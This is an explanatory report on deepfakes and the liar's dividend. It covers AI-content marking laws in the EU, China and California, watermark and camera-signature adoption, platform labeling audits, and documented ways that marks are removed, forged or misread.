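Teaching people about deepfakes doesn't always make them doubt real media. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five ways of teaching people to recognise deepfake images. The textual and visual lessons made people better at recognising deepfakes, and none of the five detectably changed how well people judged real images. Perhaps lessons cause less doubt than general warnings because they give people something specific to check. But this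 experiment used still images, and the studies of general warnings concerned news more broadly, so neither establishes how a deepfake warning affects belief in a real video.

Suspicion is also hard to measure outside surveys. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) classifies comments under footage from Sudan as trusting, distrusting, indifferent or irrelevant. Its "distrusting" group includes comments that doubt the footage and comments that doubt only the story told with it. This makes sense for short, angry comments, which often don't separate the two, but it means we can't use the number of distrusting comments to work out how many people suspected AI.

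### When someone calls real evidence fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. It requires both a general suspicion that evidence might be fake and someone to claim that it is.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals fake. Its five studies, run between February 2021 and November 2022, included 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two of the studies others watched the video. They then saw either no response or an invented statement from the politician claiming that the story or video was fake. One version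 stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another accused the politician's opponents. Finally, participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| Politician's claim | Scandal in text, four studies combined | Scandal on video, February 2021 | Scandal on video, November 2022 |
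|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.17 | No detectable gain | No detectable gain |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.21 | No detectable gain | 0.14 |

In the first study, 44% of people who read a text report of the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. That fell to between 32% and 34% among people who saw a false claim that the report was misinformation. Even supporters of the other party moved in the politician's favour.

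The claims mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues think people find a video harder to dismiss, but they mention another possible reason. In the text version the politician denied the story, while in the video version the politician alleged that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more elaborate claim. They also can't say why accusing opponents worked against video in 2022 but not in 2021. The 2022 study came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. If greater awareness explains the difference, the 2021 result is already a poor guide to the present.

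It is less clear how much of this dividend comes from the existence of fakes, since politicians have always been able to deny things. In the one study that compared responses directly, claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but its advantage over a plain denial was only 0.06 and could have been due to chance. Either deepfakes and fake news add little to what a plain denial already achieved, or they have made plain denials more believable too. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no comparison from before people worried about fakes.

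The lie didn't always work by changing what people believed about the scandal. The earlier studies found no clear effect on belief, but the last one, which used text only, asked more precisely whether the politician had "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some people may also have liked the politician more for fighting back, whether or not they accepted the excuse. The claims had no detectable effect on trust in the media compared with silence, although a single exposure is a weak test of an effect that might build up over years.

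Grohmann and colleagues tested video again in early 2024 and found a much larger effect. They showed each of 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, but at about 3 after the apology. The average difference was 1.2 points, or about one standard deviation.

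This result conflicts with the earlier one less than it seems to. Schiff and colleagues compared deepfake claims with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology, which amounts to admitting the offence. The second study had no silent group, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the lie helping and how much from the apology hurting. People who read the deepfake claim found the video more suspect, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.2 points. The rest may mostly reflect the harm of admitting to being drunk at work. The viewers had also never heard of the politicians, so they had no earlier impressions to weigh against the excuse.

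The ratings of the videos themselves are more worrying. Viewers rated each video from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 meaning "undecided". They gave one of the two real videos an average of 4.1 even after its subject had apologized and so accepted it as genuine. The researchers had shown everyone a definition of deepfakes before asking, which may have encouraged doubt. Still, viewers who start out undecided don't need much persuading that a real video is fake.

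Fact-checking may remove the liar's dividend. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of Schiff and colleagues' work, reports that fact-checking eliminated the gains in support in another of their experiments. A signed original could make fact-checking much quicker.

In court, a false denial can help the person who makes it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who faces a video of an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the voice. The claim may delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts or reduce the weight the judges give to the video. Surveys that ask people whom they support can't measure these effects.

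### Testing at realistic levels of signing

The experiments on general suspicion took place in conditions much like those most people face now. Adena and colleagues showed readers an unsigned photograph, and nothing led them to expect a signature. The scandal videos in the experiments on strategic denial also came with no signed records. Both sets of results apply reasonably well while few people sign their media, but they don't show what will happen if signing becomes common.

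None of these experiments measured the penalty for lacking a signature, at any level of adoption. Feng and colleagues came closest, but they skipped partial adoption and tested a feed in which everything had a record. A direct test would show people the same unsigned real photograph in feeds where 2%, 50% or 90% of the other real pictures are signed, and compare how many believe it.

The penalty in such a test might be small at first. In the earlier example with a base rate of 40%, raising the signed share of real pictures from 2% to 50% should lower confidence in an unsigned one by about 17 points. But Pawelczyk and colleagues' participants responded to missing AI labels only about a sixth as strongly as Bayes' theorem implied. If people responded just as weakly to missing signatures, confidence would fall by only about 3 points, or about 8 points if 90% of real pictures were signed. A study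 in which each person judged one picture would probably need several thousand participants to detect the smaller drop. People might respond more strongly, though, as Feng and colleagues' participants did when the display showed that something was wrong with a record.

Strategic denial could become easier or harder as signing spreads. A politician would find it harder to call a video fake if it carried a valid signature from the camera. If the video had no signature, the politician could cite that as a reason to doubt it, and the argument would sound more convincing as more other videos were signed. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could repeat Schiff and colleagues' video experiment with signed and unsigned versions of the same footage, and vary how many other videos in the feed carry signatures.

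## How much content is marked: laws, generators, platforms and cameras

The earlier calculations used invented figures for what share of AI output is marked and what share of real photographs is signed. The real figures depend on what governments require, what companies build into their products and what platforms do with uploaded files. All three changed a lot in 2025 and 2026.

### What the laws require

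The broadest marking rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to make the output recognisable to software as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as the technology allows. The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing or leave the user's material largely unchanged, so a spell checker's output needs no mark.

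Article 50 also requires notices that people can see. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is AI-made. The same goes for AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People acting privately have no such duty, so a missing label on their posts doesn't suggest that they broke the rule.

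A code of practice turns these duties into specific commitments. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing is voluntary and adds no obligations beyond the Act, but regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190, and Lawson (2026) names Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI among them. The code now has formal approval as an adequate way to comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

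The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the EU market had until 2 December to start marking. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, introduced this delay, which covered most of the chatbots and image generators people were using that summer (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Companies that miss the deadline risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The rule has applied to older systems for only a few days, so none of the measurements below can show its full effect.

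China acted earlier and gave platforms a larger role. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Generators must put a mark in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number, and in many cases they must also add a visible label. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Users can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a log for at least six months.

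Platforms must look for the metadata when someone uploads a file. What they do next depends on what they find:

| What the platform has to go on | Label it must show |
|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the file as AI-made | The content is AI-made |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-made |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-made |
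| None of these | No label |

This is a sensible way to deal with lost metadata, because the platform has two more chances to label the file and the wording tells viewers how strong the evidence is. Suppose the metadata survives in a share $m$ of AI-made uploads, users declare a share $d$, and the platform's detector recognises a share $t$. If the three are independent, the share that gets some kind of label is

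$$k=1-(1-m)(1-d)(1-t).$$

With $m=0.5$, $d=0.3$ and $t=0.5$, coverage is about 83%, although no single method catches more than half. But that figure assumes the methods are independent, and they aren't. Someone passing off a fake as real will delete the metadata and declare nothing, so only the detector can catch it and coverage falls to 50%.

Accounts of the rules differ on whether platforms must run such a detector. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes detecting and labeling suspected content as an obligation. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, which summarises an account by an official at China's internet regulator, reports that the regulator left detection optional to keep costs down. The text of the rules fits the official's account better, since it requires platforms to label suspicious content they have detected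 but doesn't specify how thoroughly they must look for it. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, uses technical tools to find and label suspected AI content that creators haven't declared.

California's AI Transparency Act covers both the marking of AI output and the signing of recordings. Its rules for generators apply to image, video and audio systems with more than a million monthly users, but not to text. The companies behind these systems must put a hidden disclosure in their output, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system. From January 2027, large platforms must check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users when it is present, and not knowingly remove it. Websites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures.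 New models of phones, cameras and recorders made for sale in the state from 2028 must sign what they record by default where technically feasible, though users can turn this off.

The platform rule could help Content Credentials more than watermarks. Content Credentials follow C2PA's open standard, whereas SynthID watermarks use Google's own technology. A platform might therefore meet the rule without checking for a SynthID watermark, even in a picture that has lost its C2PA manifest.

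India amended its internet rules in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic audio or pictures must label the results and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media companies must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to disclose when output is AI-generated and to put a clear notice on realistic fakes. The government has promised at least a year without fines.

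### What the laws miss

California's law exempts generators below its user threshold. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, but a fine has little effect on an anonymous website with no staff or money in Europe.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate. The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its other duties but not from Article 50. However, Article 50 applies to whoever provides a working system, and someone who downloads a model and generates pictures at home may be doing so without any such provider. California's rule goes further by covering the websites that host the models, but it can't affect copies people already have or copies on websites outside the state's reach.

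Whether a model's output stays marked also depends on how the watermark is added. When Stability AI and its partners released the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, the sample code added an invisible watermark in a separate step, which users could turn off by deleting a line. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria demonstrated a sturdier method, in which the developer trains the part of the model that produces the final picture to add the watermark itself. Users can't remove this watermark by deleting a line, but they can still remove it by training the model further. Text models have the same weakness as the original Stable Diffusion, because the watermark usually comes from the software that picks each word, and the person running the model controls that software. Google has released its SynthID text watermark as open source, and Google's *SynthID Detector* notes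 that any developer can build it into their own models, though developers can also leave it out.

### Which generators mark

The best baseline comes from *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), which examined 50 widely used image-generation systems before the European duty took effect. Only 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking, and four (8%) had adequate labels for deepfakes.

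The 38% is the share of systems that marked their output (19 of 50), not the share of pictures. The share of pictures that started with a mark depends on how much people used each system. It was probably above 38%, because large companies make more pictures and are more likely to mark them. But someone who wants to deceive can choose one of the 31 systems that didn't mark their output.

Several of the largest companies have since adopted SynthID. OpenAI added it to its images in May 2026, alongside Content Credentials, and to supported audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). MagicShot's *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026* (2026) put the number of watermarked images and videos at more than 100 billion in May. By 7 October the total was more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news'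 *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). If both figures count the same things, companies added the watermark to an average of roughly 570 million files a day between those dates.

That number is very large, but we can't use it alone to work out what share of AI-made files carry the watermark. We would also need to know how many files the other generators made, and nobody counts the pictures people make on their own computers.

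People check only a tiny fraction of these files. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports just over a million detection requests a day across Google's services. That is about one request for every 570 newly marked files, and some requests must be for files without a watermark. So most of the checking is left to platforms, which can check every upload automatically.

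Checking by hand became easier in October 2026, when Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Google's Gemini app could previously detect only watermarks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's website only those from OpenAI's. The new site checks images, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

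*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes the site as a way to recognise content from Google and its industry partners, so the site still misses other companies' output. It may also miss some partners' output. The voice company ElevenLabs signed up to use SynthID in May, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* doesn't list it among the partners whose files the site can check. That list may be incomplete. The supported formats don't include text.

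Google is also adding checks for signed records to its products. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in May that the checks would show whether a file came from AI or a camera and whether someone had edited it with AI, The National (2026) reported. These checks can help identify pictures from a generator that uses Content Credentials but not SynthID, which the watermark check would miss.

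### Text

Text is much further behind, partly because the large companies have only just begun to mark it. Anthropic now lists 19 Claude models that watermark their text, including some released before the August deadline. The watermark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Signed records for files are less widespread, because some of those services don't offer Claude's file-making features.

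The watermark covers different text from what people usually call AI writing. If Claude translates a person's essay, Claude chooses every word, so the translation carries a watermark even though the ideas and argument are human. If Claude only corrects the essay's grammar, it may choose too few of the words for a detector to find the watermark.

OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, covers only eligible text in the EU by default, so the lack of a watermark is weak evidence that an essay written in Canada didn't come from ChatGPT. Rijo reports that when OpenAI sets the detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked text, it recognises about 80% of watermarked passages 200 tokens long (roughly 150 English words). Detection falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

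By those figures, if ChatGPT watermarks its output, finding no watermark in an unedited passage multiplies the odds that ChatGPT wrote it by $0.20/0.99$, cutting them to about a fifth. If a student has rewritten one word in four, whether to hide something or to improve the essay, the factor is $0.83/0.99$, and the odds fall by only about a sixth.

Few people can run either company's text detector because both restrict access. Ball criticises this arrangement because a provider can satisfy the law with a mark that readers cannot see.

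### What platforms do with the marks

Most people never upload a picture to a checking website and rely on the platform to label it. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has twice tested how often platforms do this. In the first audit, in October 2025, platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of its test posts.

For the second audit, Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. The share of posts labeled rose on every platform except Instagram. The last column of the table gives the chance that an unlabeled post is AI-made, assuming that 40% of all posts are AI-made, that the platform labels other AI content at the same rate as the test posts, and that it never labels real content by mistake.

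| Platform | AI posts labeled | Chance that an unlabeled post is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 18% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 18% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 25% |
| TikTok | About a third | 31% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 36% |

A missing label therefore means something different on each platform. On LinkedIn, it reduces the odds that a post is AI-made by two thirds, while on Instagram it hardly changes them. Someone who learned to trust unlabeled pictures on LinkedIn would be wrong to do the same on Instagram.

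Whether a post got a label depended on how the content was made, which device uploaded it and which platform received it. Some labels were lost when the content was generated. Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to files from its meta.ai generator, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee, so a platform that looked for them would find none. Other labels must have been lost later. A picture can lose its metadata if an app converts or compresses it before upload, and a platform can receive an intact mark and still not show a label.

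Indicator links the progress since the first audit partly to Google, which had started applying C2PA metadata more consistently and so gave every platform more to read. Platforms also affect how much content gets labeled, since differences among generators alone would not explain why LinkedIn's rate was nearly five times Instagram's. Brendan Quinn, who heads the news industry standards body IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the engineers to adopt C2PA immediately and lack only the will.

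These rates are probably higher than those for AI content as a whole. All the files came from three large companies that had publicly committed to marking, and the person who posted them wasn't trying to hide anything. Including content from a generator that never marks would have lowered the rates. They may have risen since the audit, which seems to predate the EU's August deadline because Indicator describes laws on AI labels as approved or about to take effect. Meta has also signed the EU code since then, if Lawson's list is correct, and should now be marking its output.

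Instagram's labeling rate of 14% falls within the rough break-even range of 11% to 17% calculated earlier from the German experiment, so it isn't clear whether its labels reduce or increase belief in AI images overall. LinkedIn and Pinterest are well above that range. But if their unlabeled fakes do about ten times as much harm as the labeled ones, even a 67% labeling rate would only roughly break even.

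### A platform that uses its own detector

The music streaming service Deezer uses its own software to check uploaded tracks for traces that AI music generators leave in the sound, so it doesn't rely on generators to mark their output. Deezer's researchers have trained detectors of this kind that were 99.8% accurate in tests, but warned that altered audio and unfamiliar generators could cause more errors.

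In October 2026 Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and in 2025 as many as 85% of those plays were faked to collect royalties.

The base rate depends on whether the question is about uploads or plays. AI-made tracks account for about 50% of new uploads but only around 2% of plays. If the detector catches 95% of AI tracks and flags almost no human ones, an unflagged upload has about a 5% chance of being AI-made, and an unflagged play has about a 0.1% chance.

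Music suits this approach unusually well. Most AI songs on a streaming service probably come from a few popular generators, and Deezer can collect as many samples from them as it needs. It also receives the sound file directly from a distributor, whereas a picture on social media may have been screenshotted more than once. But Deezer counts only the tracks that its detector caught, so the 90,000 would exclude tracks from any generator the software couldn't recognise. Deezer can measure how well the detector works on known generators, but not how many tracks come from unknown ones.

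### Which cameras and phones sign

Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in 2023. Sony, Canon and Nikon have since offered signing on some of their professional cameras, in some cases only to news organisations or as a separate service. Nikon introduced it on the Z6III in 2025 but suspended the service within weeks because of a security flaw.

Phones matter more because they take most of the world's photographs. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo from its own camera app by default. Not every phone that supports C2PA does this. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones launched with Content Credentials only for pictures edited with AI, which leaves ordinary snapshots unsigned. Apple's adoption of SynthID will help people recognise output from Apple's AI tools, but it won't give iPhone photographs a signature.

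Signatures also vary in how much they prove. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, because someone with physical access may be able to extract the signing key or feed the camera a false picture. They want manufacturers to protect the keys in secure hardware, as Google does in the Pixel 10. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, certificates can record how secure the signing device is, and C2PA keeps a public registry of products that meet its requirements. Platforms could use this security information to treat a well-protected phone differently from an older camera, but they still have to decide how to explain the difference to viewers.

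The registry lists products, not photographs, and there appears to be no published estimate of the share of real photos that carry a signature. A simple calculation suggests that it is very small. If 1% of all photographs come from devices that sign by default, and half of the signatures survive until someone sees the picture, then $a$, the share of authentic pictures with a readable signature, is 0.5%. The 1% figure may be generous, because Pixels are a small part of the phone market and only recent ones sign. With a base rate of 40%, the chance that an unsigned picture is AI-made is 40.1%, so a missing signature gives the viewer almost no information.

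The share is probably higher for press photographs, since news agencies have cameras that can sign them and a reason to do so. But the signature still has to survive the editing software, the newspaper's website and any copying to social media.

Adoption could rise quickly if a large phone maker turned signing on by default in its new models. If its phones took a quarter of the world's photographs and its customers replaced a quarter of their phones each year, the share of photos signed at capture would grow by about six percentage points a year. California's 2028 rule could start this process across the industry, because manufacturers may find it easier to sell the same phone everywhere. Signing would still take several years to reach most photographs, and people with old phones would benefit last.

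### A rough range for effective coverage

Nobody has measured effective coverage for AI content as a whole, but the figures above give a rough range. Each estimate in the table is the share of AI items that come from generators that mark their output, multiplied by the share of those items in which a particular kind of checker would find the mark or see a label. The last column again assumes a base rate of 40% and no false marks.

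| Who is checking | From generators that mark | Mark found or label seen | Effective coverage | Chance that an item with no mark or label is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker with public tools, images | 40–90% | 60–90% | 24–81% | 11–34% |
| Reader of a social media feed, images | 40–90% | 14–67% | 6–60% | 21–39% |
| Organisation with access to text detectors | 20–60% | 17–80% | 3–48% | 26–39% |
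| Reader with no text detector | 20–60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Some of these inputs are measurements and others are guesses. For images, the 40% comes from Rijsbosch and colleagues' count of systems, and the 90% assumes that a few large companies make nearly all AI pictures. The fact-checker's range of 60–90% is a judgment. SynthID survives most ordinary handling, but some generators add only metadata, which is easily lost. The feed reader's range runs from Instagram's result to LinkedIn's. For text, the detection range comes from OpenAI's figures for edited and unedited passages. The share of text from generators that watermark is the weakest guess in the table, since it depends on how much AI text people generate outside the EU and with open-weight models.

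The ranges are wide, but even in the best case, someone scrolling a feed faces about a one-in-five chance that an unlabeled picture is AI-made. A fact-checker can learn considerably more by running the public tools on the same picture. For text, a clean result is weak evidence that a person wrote it, even for an organisation with access to the detectors, and an ordinary reader has no evidence either way.

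These are averages over all AI content, and coverage of deceptive items is probably lower in every row.

The upper ends of the ranges should become more realistic during 2027. The European deadline for older systems should raise the share of output that generators mark, and California's platform rule should raise the share of marks that lead to a visible label. A third audit like Indicator's could test both predictions, especially if it included files from open-weight models and small websites as well as the three large companies.

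## How deceivers use the gap: recorded cases and security tests

Deceivers can exploit incomplete marking to pass off a fake as real. They can use a generator that doesn't mark its output, remove a mark, or get a valid signature for something synthetic. They can also discredit a real recording by putting an AI mark on it or by dismissing it because nothing proves where it came from.

Young and colleagues divide the technical attacks into misattribution, removal and denial of service. Misattribution makes a file appear to come from the wrong source, or makes real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Removal erases the evidence of origin. Denial of service overloads a checking service or takes it offline, perhaps just before a disinformation campaign that depends on timing. While the service is down, effective coverage is zero for everyone who relies on it, even if every generator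 marks its output.

Using an unmarked generator and dismissing unsigned footage don't involve tampering with a file or a service, so better security can't prevent either.

### Using a generator that doesn't mark

In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tested Google's SynthID Detector website on 7 October 2026, the day it opened to everyone. The test picture was a fake of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot, made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The site found no watermark and reported that AI from a SynthID partner was unlikely to have made the picture, but that another company's AI might have. This was accurate, but Novak expects plenty of people to take the missing watermark as a sign that such a picture is real.

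Switching generators takes no technical skill, though the result may be less realistic. Novak found the Grok picture much less convincing than a version from Google's Gemini.

Checkers can still use software that looks for traces of AI in the content itself, which Young and colleagues call the main defence against open-source models. They estimate that proprietary detectors are about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool the detector. Off-the-shelf image detectors scored below 70% in difficult tests, and deliberate attacks have cut the share of AI content that some detectors catch to below 30%.

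### Removing the mark

OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app on 30 September 2025. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), it promised that every video would have a visible logo and a C2PA manifest, and that its internal search tools could trace videos back to Sora. Within a week, people were posting tutorials on removing the logo, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). *OpenAI’s Sora*, from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, describes a test in which a free online tool removed the logo in about four minutes. The tool left slight blurring, but NewsGuard thought an unsuspecting viewer could still think the video was real.

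Many platforms strip manifests from uploads, so a video without its logo could reach viewers with no readable sign of its origin. OpenAI might still have recognised the video through its internal search, but viewers and fact-checkers couldn't use that search. OpenAI later said that "many" Sora videos had visible watermarks, having earlier said that all of them did. It closed the app in April 2026.

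People can also lose a label without using a removal tool. In October 2026, a video of a huge wave swamping a ship spread on X as real footage. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026) found that copies labeled as AI-generated had been online since at least March. A label is usually attached to the post, not the file, so anyone who downloads a video and reposts it can leave the label behind. Nobody knows who made this video or whether the people who reposted it knew it was fake.

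Some AI-generated fakes fool people even when they are marked. In June 2025, a clip of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole in Mexico City went viral. It showed the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, and contained a SynthID watermark, but viewers mistook it for television news, according to Annie Lab's *False* (2025), a fact-check from Hong Kong.

Invisible watermarks are harder to remove than logos, but they vary a lot. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, instead of SynthID, according to EBU Spotlight. In July 2026, Reuters made 40 images with Meta's Muse Image model and ran them through Meta's detector. The detector verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to a third to a half of their original size, GDN Online reported. With only 40 images, the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A deceiver who crops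 an image also loses part of it, though perhaps not a part that matters.

SynthID worked better in a case from the same month. A fake picture that appeared to show Senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed went viral on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, which had survived screenshots across platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

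Skilled attackers can remove much sturdier watermarks. In a public contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the invisible watermarks with negligible loss of image quality. Young and colleagues cite similar results for speech, as well as research in which editing pictures with AI models broke watermarks designed to survive conventional changes. These results show what experts can do, so they would be poor estimates of how often watermarks disappear in everyday use.

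*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023, cited by Young and colleagues) proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker can erase any watermark without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still good enough. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes could turn any good version into practically any other.

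The proof depends on the fact that a useful detector must rarely flag content that nobody watermarked, so it has to treat nearly all the good versions as unmarked. After enough changes, the attacker's version is close to a random pick from those good versions. If the detector's false-positive rate is 0.1%, it has only about a 0.1% chance of flagging the attacker's version. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's secret key, or a model as good as the one that made the original.

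The theorem doesn't show that removal is quick or cheap, and its assumption about random changes is more realistic for some kinds of content than others. There are countless good essays on most subjects, but someone who needs a fake photograph to keep a particular face, room and gesture would accept far fewer versions, and small changes might not lead from one to another. A watermark that isn't strong in the theorem's sense can still defeat people who make little effort to remove it.

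Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, argue that technical measures alone can't stop the spread of malicious AI content. They suggest that governments could help bring about independent tests of these tools. Such tests would be useful because the best public figure for Meta's detector comes from a test journalists ran on 40 pictures.

### Making real footage look synthetic

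Someone can discredit a real photograph without forging a mark. In an example from Young and colleagues, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real picture, and the tool correctly records that AI altered it. A checking site that reads only the watermark may then report that the picture is AI-generated or modified, without showing how small the change was. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. They recommend showing the original picture as well as the edited area, which would let viewers judge whether the edit matters.

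An attacker can also leave the real picture alone and use AI to make a similar one. A detector will correctly identify the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker can present that result as evidence that the original is fake.

Ro Khanna's football picture showed how easily this can happen by accident. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detection tool had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

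Detectors that don't rely on marks can cause the same problem. NewsGuard examined a video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café. Social media users who claimed that Netanyahu had been killed posted a result from the detector Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated. Comparisons with other images and videos of the same café confirmed that the video was real. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background slightly and caused the false result.

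Chatbots can also make mistakes when they check for watermarks. Lead Stories (2026) found in July that when its staff gave Gemini two files in the same conversation, the result for the first tended to carry over to the second. For instance, after checking an image with no watermark, Gemini failed to find the watermark in a video. A screenshot of that result could look like proof that the video wasn't AI-generated.

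None of these cases shows that somebody deliberately marked real content as AI-made, but we can estimate how much damage that would do. Suppose 40% of items are AI-made, half of those carry a mark, and 1% of real items carry a false one. A marked item then has a 97% chance of being AI-made. If attackers put marks on one real item in ten, the chance falls to 77%. Attackers might never reach that rate across a whole platform, but they could reach it among the videos of one disputed killing or protest.

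Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy defence against a claim that a real picture is fake. A photographer with only an unsigned original could still show it to a fact-checker, but it would be weaker evidence.

### Getting a valid signature for a fake

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a security flaw on 4 September. The photographer Adam Horshack had obtained a valid signature for a picture taken with a camera that couldn't sign. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack later got a Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

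Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, but the false pictures still passed verification because the available tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced them to, the pictures failed as they should. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites continued to accept the pictures. Cameras that already had certificates could also keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

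The revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon told them the signed records on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. The signing service was still off almost a year later, in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Young and colleagues describe a version of this attack in which the attacker removes the marks from an AI picture, then uses a stolen certificate to sign it again with a statement that a camera took it. A good checking tool can reject the signature, but only after someone has noticed and reported the theft and the tool's list of trusted signers is up to date. A fake that needs to be believed for only one day, such as the day before an election, might do its damage before then.

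Camera makers can make such attacks harder. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution can check whether a camera photographed a three-dimensional subject rather than a picture on a screen, although in December 2026 it covered only still images. Horshack's pug was an exact digital copy of an AI picture, so manufacturers also need to protect the image data inside the camera before it is signed.

A few false camera signatures make signatures much less reliable when few real pictures are signed. Suppose that 40% of pictures are AI-made and that one in 500 of those has a valid camera signature. If 2% of real pictures are signed, about 6% of all signed pictures are AI-made. If 90% of real pictures are signed, only about 0.15% of signed pictures are AI-made. Security failures therefore weaken signatures most now, while camera makers are still introducing them.

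### Dismissing footage with no proof of origin

People were calling real recordings fake before signing became an issue. RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025) gives two examples. Tesla's lawyers tried this with recorded claims by the company's chief executive, and an Australian politician tried to discredit footage of himself snorting a white substance. Neither denial seems to have depended on a missing signature. In experiments on the liar's dividend, politicians also gained support by calling a real scandal fake, without mentioning signatures.

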